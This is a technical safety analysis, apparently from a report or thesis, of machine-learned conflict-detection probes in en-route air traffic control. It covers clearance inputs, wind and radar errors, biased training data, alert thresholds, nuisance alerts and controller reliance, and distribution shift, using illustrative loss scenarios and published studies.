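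### Clearances the probe does not know of

An aircraft's past track does not reveal the next instruction it will receive. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that most predictors nevertheless infer a pilot's intentions from the track. Hodgkin and colleagues think models that simply continue an observed sequence are of limited use in en-route airspace, where clearances determine what aircraft do and a prediction may have to include a manoeuvre that has not begun.

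More training data does not solve the problem of unusual clearances. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1.15 million stretches of recorded flight over the San Francisco Bay Area to predict a range of future paths from an aircraft's observed history. The predicted paths match past traffic well enough to reproduce the shape of a published departure route, which is useful when a flight does what earlier flights did. But when a controller issues an unusual clearance, a model of this kind will probably keep predicting the usual path until the aircraft visibly departs from it.

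- **LS-2 (UCA-1):** The tactical controller has cleared A to FL340 and later clears it by radio to FL390, but does not enter the new height. The probe predicts that A will level off 1,000 feet below B and gives no warning. The controller checks the list, sees nothing about A and B, and gives neither crew a new instruction.

A conventional probe would also miss this conflict. A learned probe can miss such a conflict even if the controller enters every clearance, because the developers may not have given the model clearances as an input.

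Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating spoken instructions into flight trajectory prediction*, measured how much controllers' spoken instructions improve predictions. They gave a learned predictor the text of the instructions along with the radar track, using nine days of Chinese traffic from February 2021. For predictions five minutes ahead, the average position error fell from 1.55 to 1.22 nautical miles, and the average height error fell from about 570 to 320 feet. In one example, a controller had cleared an aircraft to climb to 10,400 metres. Without the instruction, the model predicted that the aircraft would level off at about 10,100 metres. The difference of about 980 feet is nearly the whole vertical separation minimum.

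Even a tool that receives the clearance cannot determine from it when the crew will act. Guo and colleagues found that some flights had not begun the manoeuvre 20 seconds after the instruction. In a climb at 2,000 feet a minute, that delay puts an aircraft about 670 feet below its predicted height. A tool that takes clearances from speech can also transcribe one incorrectly and predict a climb to the wrong height.

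Other researchers try to anticipate what the controller will do. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a model that predicts how many clearances each aircraft will soon receive. This count could indicate that a flight's path is about to change, so a probe could use it to treat a prediction with more caution. The probe could not use it to correct the prediction, because the count does not give the new altitude or heading.

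Published accuracy figures may come from tests in which the tool had the clearances. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, simulated a week of traffic from recorded positions, routes and clearances. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 1,009 feet a minute with BADA and 566 with a learned version, whose thrust, drag and speed they had fitted to local traffic. Errors as large as the 900 feet a minute in the worked encounter are therefore common when table-based models predict descents. The learned version was clearly more accurate, but a probe that lacked some of the clearances could not be expected to match it.

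### Wind and surveillance data

The same test was also favourable because Pepper, Keane and colleagues used a reanalysis for the wind, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical model. An operational tool has only a forecast, and the one available to the London controllers comes at three-hour intervals.

Wind matters most for the planning controller, who works furthest ahead. An aircraft following a route corrects for sideways drift, but a headwind or tailwind changes when it arrives. If the forecast along the route is wrong by 20 knots, the aircraft is 5 nautical miles from its predicted position after 15 minutes. When one aircraft follows another at the same height, they share most of this error, so the distance between them changes little. On crossing routes, the error can bring them closer together than predicted.

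- **LS-3 (UCA-3):** The planning controller agrees FL350 as the entry height for a flight that will cross another at right angles. The probe predicts that the flight will be 8 nautical miles behind the other in reaching the crossing, which gives a smallest distance of 5.7, and shows no warning. The headwind is 20 knots weaker than forecast, so after 15 minutes the flight is only 3 miles behind and the smallest distance is 2.1.

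Surveillance errors act over shorter times. In 50 of the 636 climbs in the 2022 study of climbing aircraft, the aircraft seemed at some point to drop by up to 100 feet between radar returns, which Pepper, Thomas and colleagues attributed to noise. An error of 100 feet is harmless for the height itself, but over six seconds it changes the calculated climb rate by 1,000 feet a minute. For A in the worked encounter, the climb rate calculated from two successive returns could therefore be 100 or 2,100 feet a minute, and with either rate a straight-line prediction would miss the conflict.

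- **LS-4 (UCA-8):** The tactical controller has turned A away from B. One wrong height report makes A seem to be climbing fast enough to pass above B, and the probe removes the warning. The controller concludes that the danger is over and lets A rejoin its route before B has passed.

STCA may use the same faulty report, so an analyst cannot assume it will still catch the conflict. Engineers can reduce the effect of noise by calculating the climb rate over a longer period. Over a minute, a 100-foot error changes the calculated rate by only 100 feet a minute, but a real change in the climb also takes longer to show.

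### Learning from traffic that controllers have already separated

A learned probe needs examples of conflicts, but controllers resolve nearly all of them. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of flights approach each other on two converging routes, that 100 would lose separation without intervention, and that controllers prevent 99 of these. The recordings show one loss of separation. A model trained directly on these recordings will estimate the risk at 0.1%, although 10% of the pairs were in conflict.

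- **LS-5 (UCA-1):** Experienced controllers in the sector always stop northbound departures at FL340 until the crossing traffic has passed. The probe has learned that these flights rarely come close and gives no warning. A tactical controller who is new to the sector takes the empty list as confirmation and lets a departure climb through the crossing traffic.

A change in traffic after training can produce a similar failure even if the examples were good.

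Engineers can try to repair the data by marking which flights a controller altered and estimating what would have happened if the controller had not intervened. The estimate requires a trajectory predictor, whose errors then enter the training data. Engineers can also create artificial conflicts from real flights.

### The Zurich detector

*Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques* (Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of EASA's development process for learned systems that used conflicts created in this way for a sector of Zurich airspace. The researchers took 15 days of position reports from June 2019 and shifted the flights' times so that aircraft entered the sector close together. This produced 60,469 aircraft pairs and 2,841,803 samples, each describing one pair at one moment.

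Of the two models trained on these samples, one estimated the smallest distance that each pair of aircraft would reach. The other classified a pair as a "situation of interest" if the aircraft would pass within 10 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. The horizontal limit is twice the separation minimum, which keeps borderline classifications away from the minimum. The distance model had a typical (root mean square) error of 3.3 nautical miles. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1, which combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of real situations that it found.

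These figures apply to fairly easy traffic. The sector starts at 35,500 feet and most aircraft in it are cruising, so the study hardly tests the slow climb in LS-1. It also leaves out weather. The data were cleaner than a live feed, because Pérez-Castán and colleagues removed tracks with ten or more errors and filled gaps with the average of the values before and after, which a probe in use cannot do because it does not yet have the later value.

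The data split casts more doubt on the scores. The paper used 63% of the samples for training, 27% for validation and 10% for the final test. It describes shuffling samples at random between training and validation, and mentions no step to keep samples from the same aircraft pair together. If each sample was assigned separately, a pair with only ten samples would have a 97% chance of appearing in both sets, and the average pair had 47. Successive samples from a pair are almost identical, so validation would largely test whether the model recognised encounters it had already seen.

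It is unclear whether this also affected the final test. Pérez-Castán and colleagues say that the test set should be "completely new" and that results on it stayed within 8%, but they don't say whether they separated it by pair or by day. Even separation by pair would not be enough, because one flight can belong to many pairs. In their work on adaptive prediction, Pepper and colleagues assigned whole days to either training or test data, partly so that the same weather would not appear in both. Without a split like this, the score of 0.99 is weak evidence of performance on new traffic.

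The study's most useful finding for a safety analyst is that performance worsened during an encounter. Pérez-Castán and colleagues expected the distance errors to shrink as the aircraft approached each other, but the errors grew. In the last interval before the closest approach, more than 7% of predictions were outliers, while the researchers suggest accepting no more than 1%. The classifier's success rate was steady until the last moment and then fell.

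They found no clear explanation for the increase. Part of it may come from the mix of samples, because the last interval also contains pairs that were already moving apart when they entered the sector. Some large errors are harmless, such as predicting 30 nautical miles when the true distance is 50. Still, a controller would naturally trust a prediction more as the aircraft get closer, and that trust would have been unjustified with this detector.

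The classification also changed at least once for 20.6% of aircraft pairs, typically when the estimated probability was near 50%. For one of the four pairs plotted, the predicted distance jumped by up to 8 nautical miles between successive predictions.

Pérez-Castán and colleagues propose making warnings more dependable by informing the controller only when both models agree. 99.9% of the remaining warnings were correct, but 16% of the real situations of interest went undetected, and 4.5% of those were conflicts. They conclude that the combination reduces missed and false alerts to 0.1%.

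The paper's own figures contradict the claimed 0.1% rate for missed alerts. Out of 1,000 real situations of interest, the combination misses 160, including about 7 conflicts. Even if the other 840 were all conflicts, the missed ones would be 0.85% of all conflicts, more than eight times the claimed rate. If fewer of the 840 were conflicts, the share would be higher. The 0.1% is the share of warnings that were false. Missed conflicts fall below 0.1% only as a share of all samples, about 95% of which contain no situation of interest.

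The distance model probably caused most of the missed detections. The classifier alone found 99% of the situations, but the combined system missed 16% because it requires both models to agree. The distance model must therefore have placed nearly all of the missed situations beyond 10 nautical miles.

These rates are per sample, not per encounter. A pair missed in one sample may trigger a warning in the next, giving the controller a late alert or perhaps even a timely one. The study does not report how many conflicting pairs produced no warning early enough to act on, which an analyst would need to know.

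### Thresholds and smoothing

Engineers can also suppress false alerts by raising the probability threshold at which the probe warns. Suppose the predictor in the worked encounter gives a normal distribution of climb rates, with a mean of 2,000 feet a minute and a standard deviation of 300. It still restarts from A's true height at each radar return. The table below shows how the threshold changes the warning time.

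| Warning threshold | Time from warning to loss of separation |
|---|---|
| 2% | 213 seconds |
| 5% | 160 seconds |
| 10% | 126 seconds |
| 20% | 101 seconds |
| 50% | 72 seconds |

When A begins to climb, the estimated probability of a loss of separation is 2.4%, so a threshold of 2% gives the full 213 seconds of warning. But if the estimate is accurate, about 41 of every 42 warnings given at that probability would be false. No controller would tolerate that for long, so engineers have good reason to choose a higher threshold, even though it also delays the true warning.

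- **LS-6 (UCA-6):** After complaints about false alerts, engineers raise the threshold from 5% to 20%. The warning about A and B now appears 101 seconds before the loss of separation instead of 160. The tactical controller sees no warning when checking the list, turns to a problem elsewhere in the sector, and tells A to descend too late.

Predicting too narrow a range of climb rates has the same effect. With a standard deviation of 200 feet a minute instead of 300, a 5% threshold gives 114 seconds' warning instead of 160. This could happen if engineers trained the predictor on one airline's flights and used it for several airlines with different climb procedures, and they would still see the same 5% setting. Pepper and colleagues plotted ranges for their adaptive predictor but left testing the ranges' calibration to later work, so a probe built on it could not yet rely on such a threshold.

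Smoothing adds a further delay. A warning that appears and disappears is distracting and, as LS-4 shows, can be dangerous. Pérez-Castán and colleagues suggest averaging the last several predictions to smooth the jumps in their distance estimates. Averaging ten predictions would reduce the effect of a single 8-mile error to 0.8 miles. But it would also shrink the first sign of a real change by the same factor, because the software cannot at first distinguish noise from the start of a trend.

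Suppose the probe in the worked encounter uses only the assumed rate of 2,000 feet a minute and averages its last ten predictions of A's height. Radar returns arrive every six seconds, so those predictions are 27 seconds old on average. Because the predicted height falls steadily, the warning comes 27 seconds later, at 168 seconds instead of 141. Only 45 seconds remain, and A has already passed FL340.

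- **LS-7 (UCA-6):** The tactical controller reacts to the smoothed warning at once and tells A to descend. The crew begins the descent 30 seconds later, with 15 seconds left. A is still about 750 feet below B when the two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other, and they lose separation.

Requiring three positive predictions in a row would add only 12 seconds of delay. But if the prediction keeps flipping between positive and negative, as it did for a fifth of the Zurich pairs, each negative restarts the count and the warning may never appear.

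## Tracing nuisance alerts to lost or misplaced reliance

Unneeded warnings can contribute directly to three of the unsafe control actions in the example sector (UCA-1, UCA-4 and UCA-7). They also do harm indirectly when engineers raise the warning threshold to suppress them. The sector, its scenarios and the worked calculations are illustrative.

Researchers who study automation distinguish two ways of trusting a warning system. Compliance means acting on a warning when it appears. Reliance means trusting that there is no conflict when no warning appears, and so checking less for conflicts oneself. A controller may comply too little and rely too much on the same shift, by dismissing the warnings on the list while assuming that any pair of aircraft not on it is safe.

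### Why rare conflicts make false alerts common

Suppose the probe examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft a day, of which 20 are in conflict. It detects 95% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. The controllers then get 19 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 16% of the alerts are true. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs in conflict, $h$ the share of conflicts that the probe detects, and $f$ the share of other pairs that it wrongly flags.

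The same probe reaches 83% on a test set where 5% of cases are conflicts. Developers often test on sets like this because ordinary traffic contains too few conflicts to measure detection well. In the Zurich study, about 5% of the samples were situations of interest. The probe classifies about 99% of cases correctly both on the test set and in daily traffic, so the difference does not show up in overall accuracy.

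Even if the probe found all 20 conflicts, the share of true alerts would rise only from 16% to 17%. Halving the rate of wrong flags to 0.5% would raise the share to 28%. To reach 83% in daily traffic, the engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags to about 0.04%, or four false alerts a day.

A longer look-ahead time makes the problem worse. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes two aircraft heading for the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn away in 12 seconds. Software without the flight plan warns of a conflict that the turn is about to remove. Waiting a little longer would avoid the false alert but would also delay warnings of real conflicts. When a probe looks 20 minutes ahead, far more turns, level-offs and instructions are still to come, and any one of them can make its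 warning false.

Engineers can also make true alerts more common by having the tool warn of a more common event, an idea Allendoerfer and colleagues mention from research on car collision warnings. The Zurich classifier does something similar with its limit of 10 nautical miles. But a correct warning that two aircraft will pass 8 miles apart usually calls for no action, so the tool scores better without reducing the number of warnings the controller has to dismiss.

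### Correct warnings that controllers do not need

The calculation above counts only false alerts. Some of the 19 true alerts are nuisance alerts too, because the controller has already found the conflict and decided what to do. If this applied to 12 of them, only seven of the day's 119 alerts, or about 6%, would point to a conflict the controller had not already found.

Such overlap is likely, since finding conflicts is a routine part of a controller's job. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) reports that controllers at EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht start looking for conflicts before a flight enters their sector. Citing earlier research, the paper says that controllers identify and solve most conflicts when the pilot first calls in.

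Allendoerfer and colleagues list seven kinds of nuisance alert. The table below describes each in plain words, with a judgement on whether a more accurate trajectory predictor would prevent it.

| Why the warning calls for no action | Would better prediction prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The aircraft would have stayed separated anyway | Yes |
| The controller is already resolving the conflict | No, unless the probe also receives the controller's plan |
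| Another sector is handling the aircraft | No |
| The alert is louder or longer than it needs to be | No |
| The controller is using another form of separation, such as pilots keeping each other in sight | No |
| The alert returns after the controller has dealt with it | Partly, if unstable predictions bring it back |
| Faulty radar data show an aircraft that is not there, or one aircraft twice | No |

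Learned prediction mainly addresses false alerts. Developers who promise fewer nuisance alerts because their model predicts better should therefore show how many existing nuisance alerts are false.

Allendoerfer and colleagues at the FAA also measured how often controllers get alerts they do not need. They matched 607 alerts from conflict alert, the American counterpart of STCA, with recordings of what controllers said in en-route centres and approach control facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en-route airspace and 44% of those around airports. When they did respond to an aircraft involved, they had done so before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of all alerts lasted only seconds, too briefly for a response to have any effect.

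From these results they estimate that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances. The range appears to come from adding the alerts with no response to those that followed a response (62% plus two-thirds of the remaining 38% is about 87%). *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper on the same data, counts only the alerts with no response, and so reports 62% and 44%. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say which definition it uses.

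The high en-route figure may not apply to the example sector, because 52% of the aircraft involved in en-route alerts were military, training or other flights with special arrangements, which often fly close together on purpose. The lack of a radio call also does not prove that an alert was useless. The alert may have made the controller check the pair and decide to wait, or the controller may not have noticed it. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what each controller knew at the time.

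*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a still higher rate. Experts judged 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts false over 11 months in upper airspace over West Africa. That is 99.4%, although the abstract gives 99.9%. Controllers there have other tools for anticipating conflicts, including a probe that works from flight plans. The paper warns that controllers may disregard alerts when false ones are frequent and share a sound with other alarms. They would then be discounting the safety net they depend on when the probe misses a conflict.

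### From unwanted warnings to harm

Every warning takes attention, even if the controller dismisses it at once. The controller has to stop, find the two aircraft, compare their heights and paths, and then remember the interrupted task. If each check took 15 seconds, the 119 alerts in the example would take up about half an hour a day. The timing matters more than the total, because alerts tend to come when the sector is busy.

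- **LS-8 (UCA-6):** The tactical controller is about to tell A to descend when the probe lists another pair. The controller checks them, finds that they are already separated, and returns to A 20 seconds later, too late to gain 1,000 feet.

Repeated nuisance alerts may also make people respond more slowly or not at all. Allendoerfer and colleagues review research from other fields that found this, including a study in which anaesthetists acted on only 3.4% of the alarms in operating theatres. The same thing can happen without a controller deciding to ignore the tool, if they put off a check because the last several warnings on that crossing needed no action.

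- **LS-9 (UCA-1):** The probe often warns about northbound departures that will level off below the crossing traffic. When it lists A and B, the tactical controller takes the warning for another of these and attends to a different part of the sector. This time A has clearance to climb through B's height, and neither crew gets a new instruction.

People also silence alerts. An accident investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cited by Allendoerfer and colleagues, found that someone had muffled the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Most silencing is less crude. American controllers can suppress an individual alert with a keyboard entry, and the alert may not come back if the situation gets worse. Hiding a pair of aircraft on a conflict probe's list carries the same risk, even if it was the right decision at the time.

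- **LS-10 (UCA-1):** The tactical controller hides the warning about A and B because A will stop at FL340. Ten minutes later a colleague takes over the position and clears A to FL390. The probe now predicts a conflict, but the pair remains hidden.

The opposite error is complying too readily. A controller with little time to check an alert is more likely to act on a false one.

- **LS-11 (UCA-4):** The probe warns about two aircraft that would in fact pass 9 nautical miles apart. The tactical controller, busy with another pair, turns one of them at once without checking the traffic beyond it. The new heading leads towards a third aircraft.
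- **LS-12 (UCA-7):** After A has passed behind B, the averaging of past predictions keeps the warning on the list for another minute. The tactical controller waits for it to clear before letting A rejoin its route, and A enters the restricted area.

*Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists several controller errors as hazards of a monitor that gives too many alerts about aircraft leaving their cleared paths. The controller may ignore a true alert, fail to check whether an alert is valid, or rely on the monitor so much that they miss a deviation that triggers no alert.

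Conventional safety assessments can miss such effects even when they consider the hazards that warnings can create. Damidau, Save and colleagues (2010), in *Operational Safety Assessment Final Report*, assessed STCA for EUROCONTROL on the principle that a safety net can create new hazards. They used fault trees to derive numerical requirements for the alerting system, but assumed how controllers and pilots would behave. If nuisance alerts change how controllers behave, an analyst cannot keep that assumption fixed while changing the alert rate.

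### The evidence against a cry-wolf effect

The best field test in air traffic control found no "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers who get many false alerts respond late, or not at all, to true ones. We would expect this effect from the argument so far.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert, which Wickens and colleagues regard as desirable anticipation.

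This deserves more weight than an analogy with hospital alarms because it concerns working controllers and real traffic. The FAA study supports the same conclusion. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn strongly of desensitisation, but their evidence comes from other professions. In their wider sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, they found no operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft separated. When an alert came before any response, the median delay until a new instruction was 88 seconds. They interpret this delay as controllers watching how a situation developed before changing an aircraft's path, rather than as neglect.

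Controllers might keep complying despite so many false alerts because they can usually see why a conventional alert appeared, and checking takes only a few seconds. For example, two aircraft may have been converging before a planned turn. An alert that is wrong for an obvious reason damages trust less than one that seems arbitrary.

Still, neither study rules the effect out. Five facilities are few for a comparison, and if controllers at all five were equally desensitised, the comparison would show no difference. The absence of operational errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if one alert in 1,000 led to an incident, a sample of 1,573 would contain none about a fifth of the time. Before the FAA study, the NTSB had cited 11 accidents investigated between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice a conflict or low-altitude alert, or did not respond to it properly. Nuisance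 alerts may have contributed to those failures, but nobody has shown that they did.

The findings also transfer poorly to a learned probe. Conflict alert flashes, and in some facilities sounds an alarm, when little time remains. A probe adds a line to a list many minutes before the predicted conflict, so a controller can much more easily leave it for later. Some learned tools also give no predicted paths, so a controller may not be able to tell why a false alert occurred. Neither study tested a learned tool, so it is unknown whether this would reduce compliance.

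### Conflict alerts in the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The controller had received a conflict alert. The alerting system was conventional and used three algorithms to check for different kinds of encounter, so the accident provides no evidence about learned tools. It does show that the role of nuisance alerts can be hard to judge, even after a full investigation.

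According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the alert began about 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses (NTSB slides, 2026). The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter and responded about 6 seconds after the alert. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the Army crew to pass behind the jet. At the same moment, someone on the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, and the crew did not receive the words "pass behind".

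Alerts were routine in that tower. Investigators counted five activations in the last 18 minutes. Controllers told them that alerts often appeared for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after a controller had acted. All three algorithms produced the same flashing letters and sound, so the controller had to work out how serious each alert was. In the NTSB's presentation on human performance, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) calls desensitisation "a concern".

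The helicopter crew had accepted responsibility for keeping the jet in sight and avoiding it, which was the usual way of separating helicopters from airliners there. This practice sets no minimum distance, so an alert about such a pair would normally call for little or no action, much like those in the table of nuisance alerts. Wilson notes that the controller expected the crew to keep clear and that the practice had repeatedly worked. The controller therefore had some reason to regard this alert as less urgent than it was, although that is an inference, not an NTSB finding.

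The NTSB does not conclude that the controller ignored the alert. The controller responded within 6 seconds and had an exchange on another matter to finish, so this is not a clear case of someone discounting an alert because of earlier false ones. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* summarises the probable cause as the placement and inadequate review of helicopter routes near the runway approaches, together with too much dependence on visual separation. The NTSB also concludes that alerts that showed severity more clearly would take less mental effort to interpret and would likely speed up responses to the most critical ones. It recommends that the FAA develop them.

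The timing leaves little room for any loss of compliance. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that an aircraft responds at least 20 seconds after an alert, and probably later. On that estimate, 26 seconds of warning left at most 6 seconds to spare, and finishing one radio exchange took up that time.

### How a good probe can weaken the controller's search

The field studies concern compliance when reliance was low, because controllers searched for conflicts themselves and often acted before the alert. In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues did not believe that controllers relied on alerts too much, but warned that this might change as the software improved. A learned probe that worked well would be an improvement of this kind.

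Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in simulated airspace where pilots chose their own routes. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

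Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management*, compared the effects of missed conflicts and false alerts. Twelve fully qualified controllers each worked through four 30-minute scenarios while the researchers recorded their eye movements. With a reliable probe, the controllers detected conflicts faster and more accurately than by hand. Both kinds of error hurt detection, with controllers detecting only 25% of conflicts when the probe missed conflicts and 50% when it gave false alerts. With only 12 controllers, the gap between these figures may reflect the performance of a few people, and half-hour scenarios cannot show how someone behaves after a year with a tool.

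Leaving the search for conflicts to software also affects how a controller responds to a warning. De Rooij and colleagues cite earlier research in which automating only detection, and leaving resolution to controllers, made them less aware of the traffic and their resolutions less efficient. A conflict probe creates the same division of work if controllers stop searching. In the team's own earlier simulation, six controllers could delegate whole flights to an automated system. They seemed to pay less attention to the delegated flights, which made it harder to find conflicts between those flights and the ones they still controlled. That system did more than a probe does, and its designers favoured simple rules over learning, but a probe could reduce attention in the same way.

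A simple model brings compliance and reliance together. Let $m$ be the share of conflicts that the probe misses, $a$ the share of listed conflicts that controllers fail to act on, and $b$ the share of unlisted conflicts that they overlook. The share of all conflicts left unresolved is then

$$U = (1-m)\,a + m\,b$$

The first two rows of the table repeat the earlier illustration, in which unaided controllers miss 1% of conflicts. The other two add a loss of compliance and a higher threshold.

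| Situation | Missed by probe ($m$) | Listed but not acted on ($a$) | Unlisted and overlooked ($b$) | Left unresolved ($U$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers search as before | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Controllers search less | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Controllers search less and discount some warnings | 5% | 1% | 10% | 1.45% |
| Engineers raise the threshold; controllers search less | 20% | 0% | 10% | 2% |

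In the first two rows, the probe still clearly improves on 1%. Weaker searching alone makes the probe worse than no probe only if controllers overlook more than 20% of the unlisted conflicts. Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers overlooked 75% with the probe that missed conflicts, but that figure comes from a demanding simulation and is not an estimate of $b$ in an operational sector. The third row also requires a small loss of compliance, with controllers discounting just one true warning in 100.

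The model probably makes the probe look better than it is, because it treats unlisted conflicts as no harder to find than the rest. De Rooij and colleagues explain that climbing and descending flights take controllers more effort, since their speed changes and they pass through more altitudes. Learned predictors also have trouble with these flights, so the conflicts missing from the list may be the ones a controller was most likely to overlook anyway.

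- **LS-13 (UCA-3):** After a year of accurate warnings, the planning controller no longer compares each new flight's route with the crossing traffic. The probe fails to list a conflict with a slowly climbing turboprop. The controller sees nothing on the list and agrees the entry height.

The last row of the table shows the danger in the usual remedy for nuisance alerts. Suppose engineers raise the alert threshold until the probe flags only 0.1% of the pairs that are not in conflict, and detection falls from 95% to 80%. Controllers now get 16 true and 10 false alerts a day, instead of 19 true and 100 false. The share of alerts that are true rises from 16% to 62%, so controllers have more reason to trust each one. But the probe misses four conflicts a day instead of one, so it is less safe to assume that a pair without an alert is not in conflict.

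Controllers will quickly notice that 90 false alerts a day have gone, but they will find it hard to notice the second change, because a controller who trusts the list more will find fewer of the conflicts missing from it. Better compliance can therefore come with unjustified reliance on the probe.

- **LS-14 (UCA-2):** Complaints about the probe stop after engineers raise the threshold. The supervisor concludes that it is working well and keeps it in use, although it now misses conflicts that the conventional probe would show.

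## Finding predictions that shift silently with traffic conditions

A learned probe can become less safe when traffic changes while the model and its settings stay the same. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The sector, its loss scenarios and the worked calculations are again illustrative.

### Changed inputs and changed behaviour

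Let $x$ stand for what the model receives about a flight, such as aircraft type, route and present height, and $y$ for what the flight then does, such as how fast it climbs. Their joint distribution is the product of two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each kind of input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ is how flights with a given input behave. If an airline brings in a new aircraft type, $p(x)$ changes, and software can detect this by comparing incoming flights with the training data. If the airline loads its existing aircraft more heavily, the inputs may stay the same while $p(y \mid x)$ changes, because the same type on the same route now climbs more slowly. Comparing inputs can't detect this change, so someone has to compare the predictions with what the aircraft did.

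*Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (Giusti, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) defines real drift as a change in $p(y \mid x)$ and virtual drift as a change in the data that leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. Virtual drift can still be dangerous. If a model has always predicted turboprops badly and turboprops become common, its average error rises even though no aircraft behaves differently.

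A change in conditions shows up in a model's inputs only if the developers chose inputs that reflect it. Pepper and colleagues trained their 2022 model of climbing aircraft on flights from January and February 2018. The model takes only the starting height, the requested change in height and the indicated airspeed, so its range of predictions has to cover the effects of everything else, including weather and mass. Hot air is thinner and reduces engine thrust, so aircraft generally climb more slowly on a July afternoon. All three inputs could look normal then, and the model would still predict a winter climb. If temperature were an input, software could at least flag a value outside the training range.

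### The climb encounter after a shift

In the encounter between A and B, climb rates between about 675 and 1,405 feet a minute produce a conflict. Suppose the climb rates of departures like A are normally distributed, with a mean of 2,000 feet a minute and a standard deviation of 300. About 2.4% of them then fall in the conflict range. If the mean drops to 1,700 with the same standard deviation, about 16% do. By the BADA equation, an 18% increase in mass would cause this drop if drag stayed the same, but added mass also increases drag, so a smaller increase would be enough.

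In 1,000 such encounters, the number of conflicts rises from 24 to about 163. The model still assumes a mean of 2,000, so when each climb begins, the probe still estimates a 2.4% probability of a loss of separation. With a warning threshold of 5%, it lists none of these pairs at that point. Early warnings therefore do not increase, and no fault message appears because the data arrive on time and every calculation finishes.

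More warnings appear later, as radar returns show aircraft below their predicted heights, but they may leave little time to act. The average climb rate among the conflicts is now about 1,250 feet a minute. At that rate, a 5% threshold gives a warning 129 seconds before the loss of separation. A 20% threshold gives one only 67 seconds before, which leaves the controller about 5 seconds to start telling A to descend. If controllers notice the slow climbs and stop them early, even these late warnings may not appear.

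- **LS-15 (UCA-6):** An airline starts carrying fuel for the return flight on its northbound departures, and their average climb rate drops to 1,700 feet a minute. With the threshold at 20%, the probe warns about A and B 67 seconds before they lose separation. The tactical controller takes 10 seconds to check the surrounding traffic and then tells A to descend, which is too late.

### What can change

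Learned models often infer an aircraft's mass indirectly. Hodgkin and colleagues found that destination and route mattered more than the weather for estimating a Boeing 737-800's thrust in a climb. They explain that the destination and route affect how much fuel the aircraft carries, and so its mass. The inference fails if an airline changes its fuelling policy, as in LS-15, because the fuel load changes while the destination stays the same.

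Inputs from a new airline can also resemble a model's training data. Hodgkin and colleagues grouped infrequent airlines and departure airports under the label "other", which is a reasonable way to handle sparse data. But if engineers give a new airline the same label, the model will treat it like the small operators in its training data, even if the airline's climb procedures are different.

A new aircraft type is easier to spot, but the model may have little basis for predicting how it will fly. With only 461 climb segments for the Pilatus PC-12, learned models that used weather, airline and route information predicted airspeed less accurately than a model that ignored it. *On the Generalization Properties of Deep Learning for Aircraft Fuel Flow Estimation* (2024) tests models on aircraft types left out of training. Adding noise to the aircraft and engine parameters improved the estimates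 for these types, although fuel flow is easier to check than a missed conflict.

**Routes and sector boundaries.** A new departure procedure could mislead the model that Petit and colleagues trained on San Francisco traffic, just as an unusual clearance could, but for every flight that used the procedure. Moving a sector boundary can have a less visible effect. Flights may follow the same routes but change height at different points because a different controller is now responsible for them.

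*Context-Aware Generative Models for Prediction of Aircraft Ground Tracks* (2023) describes a model of one busy UK sector that learns the effects of controllers' instructions and local procedures without receiving either as an input, so developers do not have to write down every local habit. But if two sectors agree to hand flights over at FL330 instead of FL350, or a new shortcut becomes routine, such a model has no input that records the change.

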